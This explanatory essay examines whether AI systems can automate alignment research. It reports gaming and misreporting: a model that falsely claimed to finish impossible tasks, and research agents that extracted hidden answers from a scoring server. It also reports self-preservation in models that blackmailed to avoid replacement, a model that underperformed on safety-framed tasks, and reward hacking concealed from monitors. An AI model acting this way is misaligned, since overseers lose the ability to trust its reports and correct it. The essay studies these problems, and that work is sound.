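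The companies hold most of the useful records and release them selectively. The workshop report suggests that they could give governments detailed, confidential figures and publish more general ones. Much would depend on the terms of access, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

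## Does alignment research need more conceptual discovery than capabilities research?

Forecasts of automated AI research mostly concern capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. The leading companies also want to automate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when nobody is checking. If alignment research depends more on conceptual discovery than capabilities research does, automated researchers that mainly do engineering would make AI more powerful faster than they made it safer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers such a mismatch likely to lead to disaster, unless little safety work turns out to be needed.

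### Four kinds of alignment problem

Alignment covers very different problems, and one useful way to sort them is by how researchers would check a proposed solution.

| Kind of problem | Example | How researchers check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable failures in current models | A model claims to have finished a task that it hasn't | Rerun the tasks and count |
| Interpretability | A model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer | Change what happens inside the model and see whether the answer changes |
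| Oversight of stronger models | A supervisor has to train a model that is better at the task | Compare with correct answers, where people have them |
| Foundational questions | Nobody agrees on what makes a system an agent with goals | Mostly by argument |

The failures in the first row are common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites OpenAI as reporting that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. A researcher can test a remedy by rerunning the same tasks and checking whether the rate drops.

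Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a neural network. In one study that Carlsmith describes, researchers traced how a model had worked backward to a false answer, though its written reasoning suggested otherwise. They tested their explanation by altering the internal features they thought were responsible.

Research on oversight asks how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully judge. Collin Burns and colleagues created a small version of this problem in 2023 by training a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one, mistakes included. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

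performance gap recovered = (s − w) ÷ (c − w)

Here w is the weak supervisor's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that supervisor, and c is its accuracy after learning from correct answers. If these are 60%, 70% and 80%, the strong model has recovered half the gap between w and c. But calculating c requires correct answers, which people won't have for work beyond their own ability.

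One foundational question is what it means for a system to have a goal. Several groups have proposed formal definitions of agency, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show which is right.

An alignment proposal can become easier to test over time. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate, with two systems arguing opposite sides and a person judging. The models of the time allowed only simple experiments, so people had to evaluate the proposal mostly by argument. As models improved, researchers could test it more directly.

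### Why alignment might be harder to automate

The argument that alignment research needs more conceptual discovery starts with the scores that capabilities researchers can use to measure progress. Carlsmith's standard example is prediction error, which is imperfect but usually good enough to tell whether a change helped.

Some alignment work has no agreed measure of success. Researchers want to know whether a system would do something disastrous if it had the chance, but they can't safely give it the chance. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about that question. Experts often disagree in these judgments. Carlsmith notes that they don't even agree on which existing alignment research is good.

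Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth both worry that such disagreement would spoil automated research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarizes their concern as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who can't do the research themselves would train AI to repeat their bad ideas. Grading the research might be only slightly easier than doing it. For example, many people who followed a long debate in 2021 between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how suddenly AI would take off couldn't tell who was right.

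Even a good measure might work only on weak models. Yudkowsky stresses that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, when a system is powerful enough for failure to be irreversible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that earlier successes may not carry over to stronger models, since the misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch, partly because they often wrote down their intentions in their reasoning.

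Hubinger is most worried about reinforcement learning on very long tasks, such as running a company. Such training rewards a system for acquiring money and influence. If the system develops goals of its own, it also has a reason to behave well during training so that developers don't change those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. Almost two years later, developers had done so little training of this kind that there was hardly any new evidence.

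The argument's last step is that a convincing wrong answer may go unnoticed. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) compares people who delegate alignment research with the client in a comedy video. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and doesn't understand why this is impossible. An unscrupulous expert could deliver something that looked right, and the client, not knowing that the project had failed, would have no reason to try again.

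Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if the AI isn't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Training a system to win reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers catch but may leave the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same errors, so a large body of research may contain much less independent evidence than it seems to.

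Safety studies that share an assumption can provide much weaker evidence than they appear to, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each find evidence against this, and each result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1 against scheming, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. Treating the studies as independent would understate the risk about fiftyfold, even if each one was careful and honest.

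Other sciences have recovered from mistakes like this. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light traveled through an invisible ether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may have less time to correct their mistakes, because a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system. When a capabilities experiment fails, the company usually loses only time and money.

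### The case for treating it like other research

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks much of the field has already become measurable. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) describes automated auditing, in which one AI agent puts a model into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another AI judges the model's behavior. Anthropic's models improved considerably on this measure during 2025. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced, but after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data, this kind of behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Leike describes no conceptual discovery behind the fix.

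Carlsmith agrees that alignment researchers have unusually good experimental access. They can inspect everything inside a model and rerun it as often as they like, and their experiments often need less compute than capabilities research. He thinks a large part of alignment should be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics.

Leike admits that the successes so far came "on easy mode", while people could still read and understand what the models produced. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that lack clear standards and are hard to judge, and made little progress. He expects this to matter less than it might seem, because decisions that require taste take up only a small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on research. A reader replied that routine work also requires judgment, since an agent writing ordinary code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can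 double-check every such choice.

Another reply is that people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Leike said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, went further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), writing that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain.

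In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks most of his disagreement with Christiano is about whether checking work is generally easier than doing it. He doubts that it is, and uses ordinary things in his house as examples. He expects that if he researched his refrigerator thoroughly, he would find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. The manufacturer had no reason to fix them because he didn't notice them when he bought it. One commenter replied that a product can be well worth buying even if a thorough investigation would turn up possible improvements. Another pointed out that writing code can be easier than checking someone else's, because the writer can stick to methods they understand.

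A reviewer of Wentworth's earlier essay made a better case for Christiano. If people couldn't recognize good ideas they hadn't thought of, someone who solved alignment would be no more able to convince others than someone with a wrong solution. That seems too pessimistic, since good arguments spread. But Christiano's principle is about what is usually true, and a safety assessment can fail because of one overlooked flaw. Confirming that no flaws remain is much harder than confirming one that somebody has pointed out, which is often easy.

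Leike also argues that people only need to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. That system can then work on aligning the next one, so people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith, who uses Leike's older name for such a system, an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), reasons that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major new ideas that experiments can't test.

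This lowers the initial requirement, but each system's safety then depends on the assessment of the one before. Hubinger supports the plan but wants people to work on the hard problems now, because otherwise they won't know what to ask an automated researcher to do or whether it is doing it well. He also thinks some of those problems may have to be solved before the first such system is trustworthy.

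Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that the critical attempt has to succeed, but disagrees that earlier experiments can teach people nothing about it. Carlsmith argues by analogy that he doesn't have to hand his friend Bob a butcher's knife to be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. Researchers can also measure how well training carries over from easy problems to harder ones they can still check, and use the result to predict what will happen on problems they can't check. These methods work much less well on a system that deliberately behaves differently when people are watching.

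Christiano believes good alignment work is easy to recognize, but he is still concerned about the outcome. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from November 2026, Patel reports that he expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessments are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

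### Has training removed deception or hidden it?

Suppose a company trains a model like GPT-5.5 until its rate of false claims on impossible tasks falls from 29% to zero. The score would be the same whether the model had stopped trying to mislead anyone, learned to recognize tests, or learned to lie in ways that the graders miss.

A model could realistically hide its intentions. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. When the researchers penalized a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it stopped writing the intention down but kept cheating.

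The company can look for evidence that distinguishes the explanations. It could try unfamiliar tasks, though even a small mistake can reveal that a task is a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher saving an evaluation as "scheming_test.py" where the tested model can see the file name. The company could also use interpretability to look for signs that the model knows it is being tested. Leike reports that Anthropic found one dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations. After the team removed it, the model became less aware of being tested and also behaved better, which suggests that it wasn't mostly faking the improvement.

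How the company uses a lie detector matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose it seems equally likely that training removed a model's deception or only hid it, and a detector based on the model's internal activity clears 95% of honest models and 20% of deceptive ones. If the detector played no part in training and clears the model, the chance that the model is still deceptive falls from 50% to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95), or about 17%. If the company instead trains the model until the detector clears it, nearly every model will pass, deceptive or not, so passing is almost no evidence of honesty and the chance stays near 50%. Carlsmith draws this distinction between training on a detection method and using it only to validate the result.

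Researchers can estimate the 20% miss rate by building model organisms, models deliberately given a known flaw, and counting how many the detector misses. For today's models this makes the question largely empirical, as Leike and Christiano would expect. For a much more capable model, nobody knows whether deception that developed on its own would resemble the kind researchers planted. If it doesn't, the true miss rate could be far above 20% even though the calculation still looks reassuring.

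Besides having trouble verifying answers, alignment researchers can ask the wrong question, as in an example from Wentworth's 2023 essay. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. An interpretability team correctly finds that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. A manager concludes that the answer is trustworthy, but it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. A more accurate deception detector wouldn't have helped, because somebody needed to realize that a model can give a worthless answer without being deceptive. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

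### Needing new concepts and lacking ways to check

The claims that alignment needs new concepts and that its results are hard to verify often appear together, partly because "conceptual" can refer to either. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual discovery in that it reframed the problem, but it isn't conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because experiments and mathematics could test it. Research can need new concepts, be hard to verify, both, or neither.

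| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts are enough | Reducing how often a model falsely claims to have finished a task | Combining many overlapping safety studies into one estimate of risk |
| New concepts are needed | Inventing an interpretability method that recovers goals researchers have planted in a model | Working out what goals a system far smarter than people would act on |

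If alignment needs new concepts that people can easily check, the main obstacle to automating it is discovering them. Machines that can only carry out existing ideas would run out of useful things to try. That could cause a serious delay, but a company would know the problem was unsolved and could decide not to deploy the system. If the results are hard to check, the danger is greater because the company may wrongly believe it has succeeded. A more inventive machine wouldn't fix this, and might make it worse by producing ideas that people find harder to assess.

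The evidence that alignment work is hard to verify is better than the evidence that it needs more new concepts than capabilities research. Experts still disagree about which alignment work is good, Leike's team made little progress on hard-to-judge tasks, and Baker and colleagues documented a case in which training hid a model's bad intentions. The second claim rests mainly on researchers' judgment. Nobody has broken down past progress in alignment as Gundlach and colleagues did for compute efficiency, and capabilities research may need large discoveries of its own, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience.

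A new concept can also make results easier to verify. The metric "performance gap recovered" turned a vague worry about supervising stronger models into something researchers could measure, at least on tasks where they know the answers. Bowkis and colleagues want a theory of generalization that could use a system's behavior on tasks people can check to predict its behavior on tasks they can't. Developing one might well require a conceptual discovery. Researchers could test the theory's predictions on current models by withholding answers they already know, but they would still have to decide whether to trust it for a system more capable than any they had tested.

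## How well does AI do alignment research, and how much of it could be handed over?

Alignment researchers have begun to measure how much of their work AI can do. In experiments at Anthropic, AI agents did very well on alignment problems that a program can score, but models asked to judge research proposals barely beat chance.

### Supervising a stronger model

One scored problem, set up by Burns and colleagues in 2023, comes close to the hard part of alignment. In it, a strong model learns from a weaker model's judgments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chatbot answers. The weak model labeled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train the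 strong model that would overcome those mistakes.

The score was the performance gap recovered, from 0 (no better than the weak teacher) to 1 (as good as training on correct answers). The agents could not see the correct answers. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned only the score, and shared findings and code with one another on a forum.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked about 112. The people also only tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could develop new ones. The result is good evidence that automated search works cheaply on this problem, but it doesn't show what people could have invented in the same number of hours.

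Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.68, was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples that the weak model was most confident about, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Another scored 0.75 and seemed "alien" to Wen and colleagues. The strong model represents each example as a list of numbers, and examples it treats as alike have similar lists. The agent used these lists to find each example's neighbors and check whether their labels agreed with its own. It then combined this check with three other signals and trained only on the best-scoring half of the examples. Comparing neighbors and starting with easy examples are both old techniques, so these methods look more like recombinations than inventions. Even so, agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

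The agents' ideas did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code. The agents' best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they didn't extract a good enough signal from the model, and that the idea itself may still be sound.

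The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. One agent recovered hidden answers from the scoring server by changing only one prediction and checking whether the score went up. Agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect tuning to the test. The successful transfer to other tasks is therefore better evidence that the methods work.

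People still had some influence on the search. The team improved faster and finished with a higher score when each agent started with a different, loosely worded research direction than when the agents chose their own. Left to choose, they soon crowded into a few approaches. The researchers also chose the problem and put substantial effort into building datasets that were hard to cheat on. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Clark left out this work when he called choosing directions the only meaningful role that people had played. Burns and colleagues had supplied the measure of success three years earlier, which was arguably the main conceptual step.

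### Repairing ten known failures

Many alignment failures already have public tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce the failure by retraining a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterward. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

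Each failure had three to five tests. A method scored 50% on a test if it closed half the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that scored 80%, 70% and 0% would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only the easiest tests. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they didn't let agents copy answers from a stronger model.

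The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models retrained with their top methods also beat the original models on a further test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the retrained models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented faithfully. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't see a result and try again, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. The scoring was also hard on untested ideas, which got a zero if even one test showed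 no improvement. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

Human ideas can be tested more fairly by giving them to agents as starting points. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Assigned directions had helped in the weak-to-strong experiment, but those agents used an older model and worked on a problem where published methods did poorly. For well-studied failures, the literature may already contain most of the direction an agent needs.

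The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. On power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how novel the methods were, and in two extra runs they accepted only methods it rated as sufficiently new.

| Failure | Novelty of human ideas | Novelty of agents' best method | The same, with novelty required |
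|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36 | 39 | 64 |
| Power seeking | 41 | 42 | 66 |

The agents' methods were normally about as novel as the experts' ideas, which this judge rated as not very novel. When the agents had to be more original, they scored at least as well on the tests they were trying to improve. In the simulated conversations, however, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents could produce more novel methods when required, at least by the judge's standard, but they didn't need novelty to fix these failures.

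In another experiment, closer to what a company would want to automate, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, raised the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of conversation that produced the score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

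Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong experiment. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods reported in the study came from those attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted a model hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

### Judging proposals without a score

Much of alignment research has no tests like these, so somebody has to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this decision. A model sees two proposals for safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. One of the proposals, for example, would study whether a model could use clues such as response delays to get around its monitor.

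Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues shared that preference only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of the 92 remaining pairs.

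The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is only marginally better than chance. Every other model fell within that range, including Claude Opus 4.8, which matched the best experts' final scores in *TasteVal*. Skill at choosing experiments therefore doesn't seem to carry over to judging whole safety projects.

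Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model couldn't search the web.

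A larger problem is that the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Suppose the proposal experts prefer turns out to be the better project 60% of the time. A model that foresaw the results perfectly would then agree with the experts only 60% of the time, which is Fable 5's score. Fable 5 almost certainly can't foresee results this way, but the benchmark alone couldn't show it if it did. The assumed 60% may be too high, because Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for untested ideas poorly predicted how those ideas turned out.

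Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, deal with this by not treating researchers' choices as correct. They gave models 80 choices between possible next steps, taken from 19 machine learning papers, and varied the order of the options to distinguish models that consistently disagreed with the researchers from models with no stable preference. The same distinction would help explain the near-chance scores that Baig and colleagues found, which could reflect either. Trehan and Chopra also found that different models sometimes disagreed with the researchers in the same way. If such a shared preference is mistaken, asking a second model that has it won't expose the error.

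A model that agreed closely with experts would still be useful, because it could give junior researchers in minutes the feedback they now wait for. But it would inherit the experts' blind spots, and the experts' discussions suggest that some of their disagreements have no right answer. About 21% of the disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could settle many of those. To learn whether a model's judgment is good, and not just similar to the experts', researchers would have to carry out a sample of proposals, including some that experts had rejected.

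### How to divide the work

If AI takes over scored work first, it may speed up capabilities research more than the conceptual part of alignment. For example, if people must still do 10% of the work in a capabilities project and 50% in an alignment project, and AI makes the rest 20 times as fast, capabilities research becomes about 6.9 times as fast and alignment research only 1.9 times. These shares are invented, but Chen and colleagues expect a similar imbalance even within measurable alignment work. Their agents could test a method in half an hour, but more serious failures may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days, so each test would take far longer.

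The imbalance might shrink without anyone planning it. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work, so companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. This would help if the skill transfers to alignment, but the skill might come only after systems that are good mainly at engineering have made AI much more powerful.

A company that doesn't want to rely on this could put a lot of AI labor into the safety work it can already measure. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to focus on improving how people evaluate AI, including methods for detecting scheming, because this would make it safer to hand over harder research later. The experiments suggest that money isn't the main obstacle, at least with small models, since Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. But the plan needs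 measurable problems that are relevant to the dangerous ones, companies willing to use scarce chips on them, and agents that try as hard on safety research as on capabilities research. The last condition may not hold. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), which contains AI-written summaries of an OpenAI report, the model completed 40% fewer tasks when they were framed as safety research than as capabilities research.

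Researchers could also turn more of the vague problems into scored ones, as Burns and colleagues did with supervision. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is already moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. AI might do some of that design too. Chen and colleagues suggest a system that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and builds a realistic test for it. This approach depends on somebody noticing the failure first, and on the score remaining a good measure after agents have spent days trying to raise it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three automated projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task when they had to improve a proxy for it, and sometimes cheated brazenly. Using several different tests offers some protection. When the agents in Chen's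 study optimized only one, their improvements didn't generalize.

Weak-to-strong training could in principle help with problems that nobody knows how to score. If a strong model can learn reliably from flawed judgments, people could train it on their own imperfect opinions of alignment research and get a model with better judgment than theirs. Wen and colleagues hope a general solution would make this possible. So far, though, the agents' methods depend heavily on the particular models and data, as the failed test with Sonnet 4 showed. People would also have to trust the method on questions where they have no correct answers to check it against.

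Another approach keeps people in charge of direction and hands the rest to machines. Wen and colleagues favor this because time spent on well-specified problems leaves people less time for riskier questions that need human judgment. In the example with invented numbers, however, the 1.9-fold speedup already includes the gain from freeing people from routine work. To keep pace with capabilities research, the field would also need about 3.6 times as many people who could do the human half of the work equally well. The low initial agreement in *TASTE* suggests that such judgment is hard to identify, let alone hire for. The comparison of starting ideas in Chen's study suggests that people add little by choosing methods for a scored problem, so they would probably do better to choose the problems and design the tests.

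People who set the research direction also have to understand the results. Wen and colleagues could check their agents' solutions in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, and Chen's agents wrote short papers that also help people understand their work. Understanding the results was harder at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often came away with a wrong impression of what had happened. If they then chose the next direction, they would be basing it on results they had misunderstood.

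The remaining option is to slow down capabilities research until alignment catches up. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that if alignment takes a lot of work and AI can't do it, developers will have to hold back the frontier a great deal, because human researchers are slow and few. *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI laboratories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

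Slowing down requires agreement among the leading developers and some way to check that they comply. Otherwise, the least cautious company will determine how fast the others move. Slowing down also has to give alignment researchers time they can use. A limit on capabilities would delay better automated alignment researchers too. The agents that beat the 28 experts' ideas, for example, ran on a model that was close to the frontier a few months earlier. A company could reduce this conflict by assigning each new model to safety research before using it to build a successor. Outsiders would need enough access to verify what the model was working on.
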